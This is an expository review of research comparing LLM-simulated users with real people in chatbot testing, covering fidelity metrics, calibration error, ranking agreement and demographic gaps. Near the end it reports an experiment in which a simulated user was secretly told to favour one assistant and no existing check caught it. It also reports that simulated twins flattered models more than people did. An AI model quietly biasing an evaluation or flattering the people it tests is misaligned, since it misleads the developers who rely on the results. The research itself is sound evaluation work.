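Good results with one group are weak evidence about another. Hullman and colleagues argue that simulated people who match real people in one setting may still be systematically wrong in a related one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which offers a method for comparing simulated and real users, advises developers to use conversations from their own field where they have them. It also warns that simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups.

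### One simulated teenager, two decisions

Suppose a company has a chatbot for adults and creates a simulated user called Callum. He is 15, swims for a club, wants to lose weight before a competition and gets annoyed when anyone suggests talking to his parents.

Engineers first use Callum to look for faults. In 500 conversations, the chatbot writes him a crash diet 20 times. The question of interest is what to fix, and these conversations provide candidates. Callum has little influence on the decision because engineers read every failed conversation and can ignore the silly ones. If he misleads them, they waste some time. The model risk is therefore low, and the tester would only need someone who works with teenagers to confirm that the 20 conversations are believable.

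After the fixes, the chatbot gives Callum no crash diets in another 500 conversations, and a manager proposes opening it to minors. The question is now whether it is safe for them. If Callum is the only evidence, the simulation has the greatest possible influence on the decision, which is "controlling" on NASA's scale. A wrong decision could contribute to a child's serious illness or death, which is "catastrophic" on NASA's scale of consequences.

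The company would now have to show that its simulated conversations cover the ways teenagers raise the subject, including when they hide what they are doing. Callum's conversations are poor evidence of this because the engineers used them to fix the chatbot. If the company has real transcripts only from adults, teenagers are outside the range in which it has checked its simulated users, just as the foam was outside Crater's.

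*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction for devices that adjust a patient's treatment automatically. They write that a simulated patient probably needs less rigorous checking when a company uses it in early design than when the company uses it to decide which patients the device is for.

The company can reduce the model risk by giving Callum less influence. It could have clinicians test the chatbot, study conversations with teenagers who have agreed to take part, and begin with a small, closely supervised release. Park and Lee likewise graded their rib-plate simulation as high influence when it was the only evidence, and medium influence when laboratory tests accompanied it.

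### What does not carry over from engineering

Nobody has equations for human behaviour, so a safety tester cannot use physical laws to justify applying a result from simulated users to untested people or situations.

No one can read a simulated user's rules to see why it behaves as it does. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied simulations that language models had written as ordinary computer code. One reproduced a loan office's records perfectly. In those records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. When the researchers asked what would happen if someone took one second, the program still used a day, and they could see why in its code. A simulated user could have the same kind of fault, but its rules are somewhere in billions of numerical weights, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity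 Gap* (2025) describes as "opaque" and "uninspectable". The weights also change whenever the developer updates the model, so a comparison with real people may not hold for the new version.

Small changes in how a prompt is written can greatly change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the player's strategy in prose, in a list or in a table, keeping the meaning the same. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but moved another leading model's rate by only one point. Engineers also test how sensitive a simulation is to its inputs, but the format in which they record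 a bridge's load has no effect on the bridge's strength.

People also change how they use chatbots, while the properties of titanium stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than they changed when a new model replaced it, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Navaie warns against borrowing numerical targets from aviation, which aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI developers lack the accident statistics, clearly defined failures and stable conditions needed to make such a target meaningful.

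### Attempts so far

No published safety test appears to grade its simulated user by NASA's levels or the factors in V&V 40. In the closest attempt, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated organisations rather than users. They modelled AI companies, their funders and a regulator, and sorted their evidence under Sargent's four activities. They list their data sources and explain how the program withholds secret information from the simulated companies. But they compare none of the results with the real system, because nobody can observe, for example, a world in which every AI benchmark is secret.

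They therefore use the simulation only to suggest hypotheses, and require only that it get the direction and order of effects right. Even the direction was sometimes unstable. After simulated news of a cheap new rival, four of five companies put a larger share of their budgets into research, but in reruns some raised that share and others cut it. This simulation would probably reach level 1 on NASA's validation scale.

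Other researchers have arrived at parts of the engineering approach without adopting a standard. Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks when a simulation informs policy and lighter ones when it only suggests ideas. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) restricts simulated users to early design decisions, not as a replacement for studies with people. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) proposes recording each simulated user's inputs, actions, stated reasons and model version so others can check whether it followed its persona.

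## Do simulated users talk and act like real ones?

A simulated user has level fidelity if it does something as often as real users do. For example, if people say "please" or "thanks" in 15% of their messages to a shop's chatbot, a simulated customer should do so in about 15% of its own. The most direct way to check is to give people and models the same tasks with the same assistant, then compare how often each does the thing being measured. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this with 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test.

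The researchers recruited the 451 participants, all adults in the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants read a customer's instructions, played that customer in a chat with an assistant running on GPT-5.2, and typed a stop command when the task seemed finished. Three separate groups covered every task, so the researchers could also see how much groups of people differ. Each of the 31 models then played the same customers with the same assistant.

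### Measuring the gap

The researchers compared behaviour along four dimensions, mostly by searching the users' messages for particular words and patterns. Communication style includes length, politeness and punctuation. Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions, doubt and certainty, and error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

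| Dimension | Behaviour | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
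| Clarification | Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Error reaction | Messages proposing something else instead | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

For each behaviour, they calculated a Dice coefficient, which measures how close two numbers are. If *M* is the model's rate and *H* is the human rate, the score is:

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Here min(*M*, *H*) is the smaller of *M* and *H*. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. It scores only 7 for short messages. A model's score on a dimension is the average of its scores for the behaviours in that dimension.

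The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover the dimensions, and the fifth measures how closely the model's ratings of the assistant match people's. The sixth is based on calibration error, the average gap between success rates with simulated and human users across tasks grouped by difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model, scored 45.1, 86.6, 74.5 and 87.6 on the four dimensions, 74.3 on ratings and 88.1 on calibration, for an index of 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another score 92.7, which is the practical ceiling.

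The index is useful for ranking models, but a score of 76.0 doesn't mean a model is three-quarters human. Even the worst of the 31 models, which its developers had specially trained to imitate people, scored 46.9. The behaviour scores also compare averages. If half of all customers said "please" in 30% of their messages and the other half never did, a model whose simulated customers all said it in 15% of their messages would get full marks. A tester who needs to cover unusual users would learn little from that score.

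### What the simulated customers did differently

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". When asked to identify the order, the participant wrote "I am not sure", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed exactly what it wanted to return and how it wanted the refund, and thanked the assistant. Its conversation took three turns.

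The simulated customers also revealed more at the start. On a set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. It used a dash in 59% of its messages, while people used one in 1.7% of theirs.

People were blunter than simulated users when things went wrong. When the assistant opened the wrong booking, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation", twice. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the assistant to add three bags to the booking it had found. Some participants were openly accusatory, but simulated users rarely were. However, Zhou and colleagues counted hostile words across whole conversations without checking that each one followed a mistake, so their figures measure how often people complain rather than how they respond to a particular error.

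Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found even larger differences when users planned a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. They compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. The simulated users wrote 178 tokens (word fragments) per message, compared with 37 for the people. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for the people, and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, compared with 14%.

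In both groups, nearly all users began with a broad plan, and about 99% of conversations produced advice that closely matched what the user wanted. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the simulated users talked only to GPT models, while the people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and had a wider range of tasks. These mismatches could explain small differences, but hardly a sevenfold difference in how often users promised to take the advice.

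Some simulated users also have to operate a device, such as the mock phone in τ²-Bench. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested a simple version of this by asking GPT where someone would click first on a screenshot. It compared GPT's answers with those of 3,431 people in 12 existing studies by companies and other organisations. In 53% of the tasks, GPT's clicks fell in significantly different places from people's, and giving it detailed personas did little to reduce the difference.

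### Success rates and ratings

The assistant in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the user, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The researchers describe this as an "easy mode", in which the simulated customer is patient and volunteers everything the assistant needs. The assistant succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

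Politeness and full disclosure plausibly make the assistant's job easier, but the study did not change one behaviour at a time, so its results don't show how much each contributes. Some of the gap may also come from participants misreading their instructions. When *CUEing User Simulators* corrected for such failures and for faults in the test environment, success with people rose by about as much as the whole gap between 63.6% and 77.8%.

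Simulated users also rated the assistant more generously than people did. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average model's. On a three-point scale for how human the assistant seemed, GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher than people did, more than half the length of the scale. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. Human participants could see some of the assistant's intermediate steps, and a few complained that this made it wordy, which may have lowered their ratings.

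In Wang and colleagues' study, simulated users rated the assistant's level of detail 1.997 out of 2, while people who planned their own trips and meals rated it 1.651. Part of the gap comes from simulated users rating more generously, since people who read the simulated users' conversations rated the level of detail 1.873.

τ-bench's own scoring rule, which checks the final database, is not a good substitute for people's opinions either. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule had failed. Of those it had passed, they judged a third to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

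### Customers who lose interest

Simulated customers in τ-bench are supposed to pursue a goal to the end, but real customers often change their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied users who were free to do so. It used conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents who hope to find partners for their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

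Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, and cut each one at up to three points. At each cut, a model received the conversation so far and a description of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then rated the interest shown in the real and the simulated message as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).

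The simulated messages were keener than the real ones, by an average of 0.09 points for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 points for those who did not. Among the non-buyers, 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, and 40.1% showed the parent considering a purchase, compared with 21.9%. When a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked the price. But the simulated non-buyers were no more likely than the real ones to reach the point of deciding to buy.

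The error was largest just after a sales pitch, when a developer would most want accuracy. At that point, 45.3% of real parents were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. A company that tested its sales agent on these simulated parents would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

Chen also told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or curt. The average error almost disappeared, going from +0.24 to −0.04, so a tester who checked only the average would have approved the simulation. But the simulated buyers were now too reluctant, at −0.19, and the non-buyers were still slightly too keen, at +0.10. The simulated parents resisted more often, but they weren't reliably the ones whose real counterparts had resisted.

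The results held up when Chen used a different model to play the parents, and when a different model labelled the messages, but no human checked the labels. Chen's claim that the model reproduced buyers "almost exactly" is too generous. Among buyers, the share considering a purchase was 33.7% in reality and 46.6% in simulation, though most of this error disappears in the average. Despite the paper's title, Chen did not measure walking away. Chen always cut the conversation just before a message that the parent really sent, so the correct prediction was never that the parent would stop replying.

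*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely simulated users match real ones. Nine models were each given a person's opening message and the chatbot's reply from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Each model had to write what the person sent next, or indicate that the person had stopped there. Testing every model with 46 different prompts on 2,000 English conversations produced 828,000 attempts.

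The simulated users continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the model. All nine models were worse at predicting when conversations would end than a rule that stops half of them at random. Twelve people who tried the same task did better than the random rule. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but Chen's results suggest that newer models are also slow to end conversations.

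This can distort safety test results in both directions. A user who never leaves, like Ruth with her blood thinners, gives the assistant more chances to fail. But if nobody leaves, the test will also miss cases where the assistant drives people away when they most need help.

### Imitating a particular person

Simulated users can match real ones on average even if none of them resembles a specific person. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, comparing each simulated user with the person it imitates. GPT-4o inferred what each person wanted in 600 WildChat conversations by 504 people, then played that person in a new conversation. GPT-4o also judged whether the real and simulated users matched on five aspects of their behaviour.

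The simulated users matched on 24.2% of these judgments, mostly because they showed the right level of technical knowledge 93.3% of the time. For mood and personality, writing style, ways of sharing information and pacing, the rates were between 6% and 8%. For example, one student had typed "can u list three things that the government does", but the simulated version opened with "Hi there!" and asked for help in polished prose.

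The researchers then gave the model a profile of each person, with examples from the person's own messages and instructions such as leaving out full stops. The overall match rose to 45.3%, but the match on writing style reached only 26.2%. These figures are probably a little too high. In a quarter of the cases, the person had only one conversation in the collection, so the profile came from the same conversation the model was asked to reproduce. The researchers removed the quotations from those profiles but kept the style instructions.

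A simulated user's writing style can change what the assistant does. In one airline task, a simulated customer asked politely for compensation and received a $150 certificate. When the customer was given a profile based on a real person who typed in capitals, it wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the assistant took this as a request to cancel the booking.

Zhu and colleagues found that models also differ in how they act out emotions. When told they were "extremely distraught", Llama 3 wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now". GPT-5-mini wrote messages more than twice as long when given such instructions. Two testers who give the same distressed persona to different models may therefore be testing their assistants on simulated users who behave very differently.

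In a further analysis of 100,000 conversations, Ivey and colleagues found that models were best at imitating people who already wrote like models, in long, polite messages with few typos. They also did better with conversations about stories than about programming. Results were similar in Chinese and Russian. A safety test that uses simulated users will therefore probably represent articulate, courteous users better than blunt or careless ones, unless the tester corrects for this.

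### Do better models make better users?

More capable models don't reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's index with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Only the GPT models clearly tended to improve, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, slightly below Claude 3 Haiku.

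A likely reason, according to Chen, is that developers train models to be helpful and responsive. As models get better at answering fully and keeping the conversation moving, they may become less convincing as customers. The choice of assistant matters less for the ranking. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five models with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, only two models changed places, and those had been 0.3 points apart.

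Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap on some measures. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6 on Zhu and colleagues' test, far above the 45.3 that GPT-4o reached with profiles. But in *TRACER* (2026), annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked out the real one more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model had written the simulated one. Both papers report much better results for models trained to play users.

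These findings are compatible, because a judge can decide that a simulated user matches a real one in mood and pace without noticing the small habits that distinguish them. Realism also depends on the subject. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding assistants, four annotators mistook the simulated programmer for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ivey and colleagues had found programming hard to simulate, but they asked for the next message a particular person sent, which is harder to produce than a message that could plausibly come from any programmer.

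### Paid participants are also imitating users

The human customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were also acting. None of them had bought an air purifier or would lose money if the refund failed. Chen argues that such participants are poor reference data for decisions, because their instructions make them more determined than a real customer may be. A participant told to return a purifier won't decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. A simulated user could therefore match these participants perfectly and still be much more persistent than real customers.

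Role-playing can also make people seem harder to serve than they are. The participant playing Daiki Johnson probably couldn't identify the order because it wasn't on the instruction sheet, but a real customer could have looked for the receipt. This makes it hard to tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small, and the answer may vary by behaviour.

The researchers also had GPT-5 score each human participant's conversation on whether the participant had played the role well and answered the survey thoughtfully, and kept only those that passed. In a trial, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one of the researchers had found acceptable. The filter may have removed participants who got bored or strayed from the task, as real customers do.

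Ivey and colleagues' results show that imitating a user is hard for people too. Their twelve human imitators came closer than the models to the original writers' sentence structure, but no closer to their vocabulary, meaning or style. The imitators had a harder job than playing Daiki Johnson, since they had to guess what a stranger wanted. Still, a low similarity score is not by itself evidence of a bad simulated user when people score no better. The models' failure to stop is stronger evidence, because people were better at stopping.

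A comparison with paid participants could support at most level 3 for validation on NASA's scale. Level 4 would require conversations that people started for their own reasons.

### What natural conversations add

In a natural conversation, the user has a real goal and is free to abandon it. WildChat began as a million conversations that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that these conversations include ambiguous requests and switches between languages, which a tester writing tidy instructions might never think of.

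Conversation logs do not record what the person wanted. Zhu and colleagues had to infer it from the first ten messages, and a wrong guess would make an accurate simulated user look inaccurate. A person who stops after two messages may have got what they needed or given up. Chen could find out what happened only because the company had payment records.

The people in the logs are not typical either. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 72% of the WildChat users they profiled were under 35 and 57% had a bachelor's degree, although their method for inferring age was right in only 56% of test cases. They found only 38 profiles of people aged 55 or over, so a tester would have very little data for checking whether Ruth, who is 61, behaves like other people her age.

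Logs show only how people treated the assistant they were using. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses WildChat logs to look for patterns in how users respond to the assistant's stance, but researchers cannot send the same person back to talk to a different assistant. They can randomly assign paid participants to different assistants, so paid participants are more useful for comparing two systems. A company should rely on its own logs, where it has them, to estimate how often customers are curt, withhold details or leave.

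## Do tests with simulated users give the same scores and rankings as tests with people?

When researchers have run the same tests with people and with simulated users, success rates have often differed, and by more for some groups of people than for others. The two kinds of test agree more on how assistants rank, mainly when the assistants differ widely in quality. Simulated users are politer than people and rarely lose interest, but this need not change a test's result. For example, an assistant that can process a refund may manage it however the customer asks.

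### The choice of simulated user changes the score

Seshadri and colleagues ran all of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model playing the customer. The assistant succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results for the same customer varied by only a few points between runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the nine-point range. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the tasks and its training data may have included them, which could explain part of the range. Whatever the cause, two companies using different simulated customers could test the same assistant on the same tasks and publish scores nine points apart.

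The researchers selected a smaller set of tasks for the comparison with people. GPT-4o played both the customer and the assistant five times on each task, and the researchers rated each task's difficulty by the number of successes, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each of the six difficulty levels. About 220 people in the United States, and about 40 each in India, Kenya and Nigeria, played the customer in four tasks each. The researchers had replaced the customers' names with codes and removed descriptions of their personalities so that neither people nor models would act out a stereotype.

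The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the American participants and 50.0% with the simulated customer. The second figure is the average of six levels running from 0% to 100%. The gap is only about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

### Calibration error

Calibration error, which also forms part of the User-Sim Index, stops such errors from cancelling out. Seshadri and colleagues calculated it by ignoring the direction of the gap at each difficulty level and taking a weighted average:

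calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. An invented example has three levels.

| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
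| Easy | 20% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 points. But the overall success rate is 50% with both simulated users and real people, so a tester who compared only the overall rates would find no error.

The real calibration error for the American participants was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated customer never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. One of these tasks was to swap a newly bought water bottle for a larger one. On tasks where the simulated customer succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39.0% of the time.

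Even a perfect simulated user would have a calibration error above zero, because any two small samples differ by chance. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in their customer-service study by comparing groups of people with one another, and found an error of 8.1 points. GPT-4o's error was barely higher, at 9.6 points, while GPT-5.1's was 17.2. Chance differences between people probably explain less of Seshadri and colleagues' 15.1-point error, because their human data comes from around 900 conversations with Americans, compared with 165 in each of Zhou and colleagues' groups. But Seshadri and colleagues had only 15 simulated conversations at each level, so the simulated rates are much less certain than the human ones.

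### Why two studies disagree about hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose models, when simulating users, made the assistant look better than it did with people. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users underestimated the assistant on hard tasks, which Zhou and colleagues did not report. Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks.

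Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by the success rate of the same simulated customer they were evaluating. At the lowest level, that customer had failed every time, so people could only match it or do better. Unless people also failed every time, the study was bound to find that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. Similarly, it could only find overestimation at the highest level. The simulated customer had probably failed some of the hardest tasks by chance, and might have succeeded occasionally in another five attempts. Zhou and colleagues instead sorted tasks by the average result across all their simulated users, so chance results from one model hardly affected the sorting, and that model's success rate could be too high or too low at any level.

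The sorting does not explain why people did so much worse at the 60% level. If luck affected the simulated customer's rate there, the rate would probably have risen slightly in a repeat, towards its average of 67.8% for all retail tasks, and the gap would have widened. The gap looks like the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found, but it is based on only three tasks.

The mix of tasks also matters. Seshadri and colleagues weighted hard and easy tasks equally, but GPT-4o's average of 67.8% implies that the full set has more easy tasks. With the natural mix, they would probably have found more inflation overall. They also used an older assistant, and Zhou and colleagues excluded participants who had played their roles badly. Neither study varied these factors separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

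Even if success rates matched, the assistant could be failing for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to judge who was at fault. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the assistant's own mistakes and too little on helping it cope with confused or imprecise customers.

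### Ranking tutors and writing assistants

A developer choosing between assistants may only need to rank them correctly, without an exact score for each. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users could produce the right ranking. In the study, 107 paid participants held 909 conversations with nine assistants. About half the conversations were maths tutoring, and in the rest people wrote an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. Participants chose their own problem or topic and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

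GPT-4o then played each participant in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a newer version of GPT-4o read the result and gave its own rating. The most successful simulated users had a profile of the person they were imitating. For tutoring, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. For writing, it also covered their style, background and preferences for the document.

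The researchers compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When the simulated users had profiles, the correlation reached 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. When they had no profiles but reasoned before each message, it was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones.

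The figures of 0.77 and 0.70 are correlations between average ratings for 27 groups of conversations, so they do not show how well the simulated users ranked the nine assistants. The researchers formed the groups by dividing each assistant's conversations into three, by the difficulty of the maths problem or the type of document. They also reported correlations for single conversations and for whole assistants.

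| What the ratings rank | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The simulated users ranked the tutors much as people did, but their ranking of the writing assistants matched people's poorly. This is partly because seven of the nine writing assistants had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so another set of participants might well have put them in a different order. The tutors' average ratings were more spread out, from 5.61 to 8.41. Giving the simulated users profiles did not improve their ranking of the tutors. The correlation was 0.97 without profiles and lower with them, although with nine tutors the difference could easily be chance.

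A correlation across the 27 groups can also be high for reasons that don't help anyone choose an assistant. If people and simulated users both give lower ratings when the maths is harder, the correlation will rise even if they disagree about which assistant is best.

Correlations for single conversations are low partly because people disagree. When two participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of it differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than a point 41.9% of the time. A simulated user could predict such individual ratings only if it had a great deal of information about the person. Dou and colleagues gave their simulated users some of this information by drawing each profile from the same conversation the model was meant to match. A developer would not have that information about future customers, so the published correlations may overstate how well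 simulated users would predict those customers' ratings.

Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the scores. When Dou and colleagues tested a larger set of assistants with their best simulated users, GPT-4o mini scored 8.56 as a tutor, compared with 7.56 from people. Of its simulated students, 76% reached the right answer, compared with 64% of its human students. The maths problems in the two tests were not identical, but the mix of difficulty was almost the same.

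The tutors ranked differently by share of right answers with simulated students than with people. Phi-3 Medium, a small model, had the highest share with people, at 79%, but was near the bottom with simulated students, at 51%. The human figure comes from only 33 conversations, because the researchers removed those in which the tutor gave the solution away at once.

Dou and colleagues' results would justify using simulated students to remove clearly worse tutors from a shortlist, but not using simulated users to choose between two good writing assistants or to tell customers what share of students will get the right answer.

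### A simulated twin for each person

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rankings with a more varied group of 530 people from 52 countries. In each of four rounds, participants talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The rounds had different themes, including controversial subjects and the participant's emotional wellbeing. All four models were versions of Llama, Meta's open model. The researchers had trained one on each participant's earlier feedback and another on everyone's feedback combined. The third had no extra training, and the fourth received a written description of the participant.

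GPT-4o then played a twin of each person, based on their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Some twins held their own conversations with the four models before ranking them. Others ranked the models after reading the real person's conversations with them.

Overall, the twins that held their own conversations put the four models in the same order as people did. The models' estimated popularity with these twins and with people had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.99 for twins that read the human conversations, though they swapped the top two models, which people had ranked almost equally. Correlations this high are easier to get with only four models, two of which people clearly preferred to the others.

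The twins were much worse at predicting individual choices. Twins that held their own conversations picked the real person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When twins read the person's conversations, this rose to 40.1%. People are not perfectly consistent either. Their own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

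Twins could be nearly useless for predicting one person's choice and still get the overall order right, because the researchers averaged almost 2,000 rounds. A sample that large reveals even a weak preference in the right direction, and errors that affect all four models equally cancel out. Position bias was one such error, because the researchers shuffled the order of the models in every round. The twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model in the list as best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. A fixed order would have given the first model a large, undeserved advantage.

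Twins and people also chose different topics. Twins favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people raised abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or British immigration, or discussed events after GPT-4o's training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid sensitive topics. If so, a safety test that lets simulated users choose the subject will tend to miss these topics, where bad answers may do the most damage. The twins' conversations were also more alike than people's, especially when the theme was emotional wellbeing.

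The four models also scored higher for sycophancy with twins than with people, by an average of 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 10, when another language model rated their replies. The twins flattered and agreed with the models far more than people did. A tester using twins could therefore rank these models correctly and still overestimate how sycophantic they are in ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly basic kind of simulated user, and that newer methods might do better.

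### How a ranking can go wrong

A ranking of a few systems is often very uncertain. *AutoSim* (2026) used simulated users to rank twelve search systems and compared the result with a ranking from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.66, so the two rankings agreed on about 83% of pairs. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.90, or about 65% to 95% of pairs. Most comparisons of assistants involve fewer than twelve systems, so they will usually be even less certain.

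Errors that favour one assistant are more dangerous than random ones, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced such an error by telling a simulated user to excuse one assistant's mistakes, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. This changed the assistants' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of checks for simulated users detected the bias. The four included the checks from SimulatorArena and the measures of behaviour in the User-Sim Index.

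Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did detect the bias when they compared the simulated ranking with one based on real users' reactions. They then tested how often this comparison gave a better score to unbiased conversations than to a set containing biased ones. It did so 99% of the time when every conversation with the favoured assistant was biased, but only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, when a tenth were. Even a direct check of the ranking could therefore miss a slight preference for one assistant. Dou and colleagues looked for one obvious risk, that a model will favour an assistant built on itself, and found no sign of it in five models that rated conversations.

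Making simulated users more lifelike does not necessarily make their rankings more accurate. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) examined a common realism test for simulated users of search engines, in which a program tries to tell their behaviour from that of real users. Across 48 cases, the test results had almost no correlation (0.09) with whether the simulated users ranked search systems correctly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulated users on 351 real working sessions. The one from SimulatorArena agreed best with the real ranking, but a different one behaved most like real users. A tester who needs a ranking should therefore check whether the simulated users correctly rank assistants that people have already compared.

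### Which groups the errors affect

A simulated user can be accurate for one group and badly wrong for another. Seshadri and colleagues recruited two groups of Americans, both divided by age: White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In the other three countries, all the participants were between 18 and 34. The simulated success rate was 50.0%, so the error for each group is the difference between that figure and the group's real success rate.

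| Group | Age | Success with people | Simulated rate too high by | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 0.8 points | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | −2.2 points | 11.3 |
| | 55+ | 52.1% | −2.1 points | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 9.0 points | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 10.1 points | 21.6 |
| | 55+ | 33.4% | 16.6 points | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 |
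| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 |

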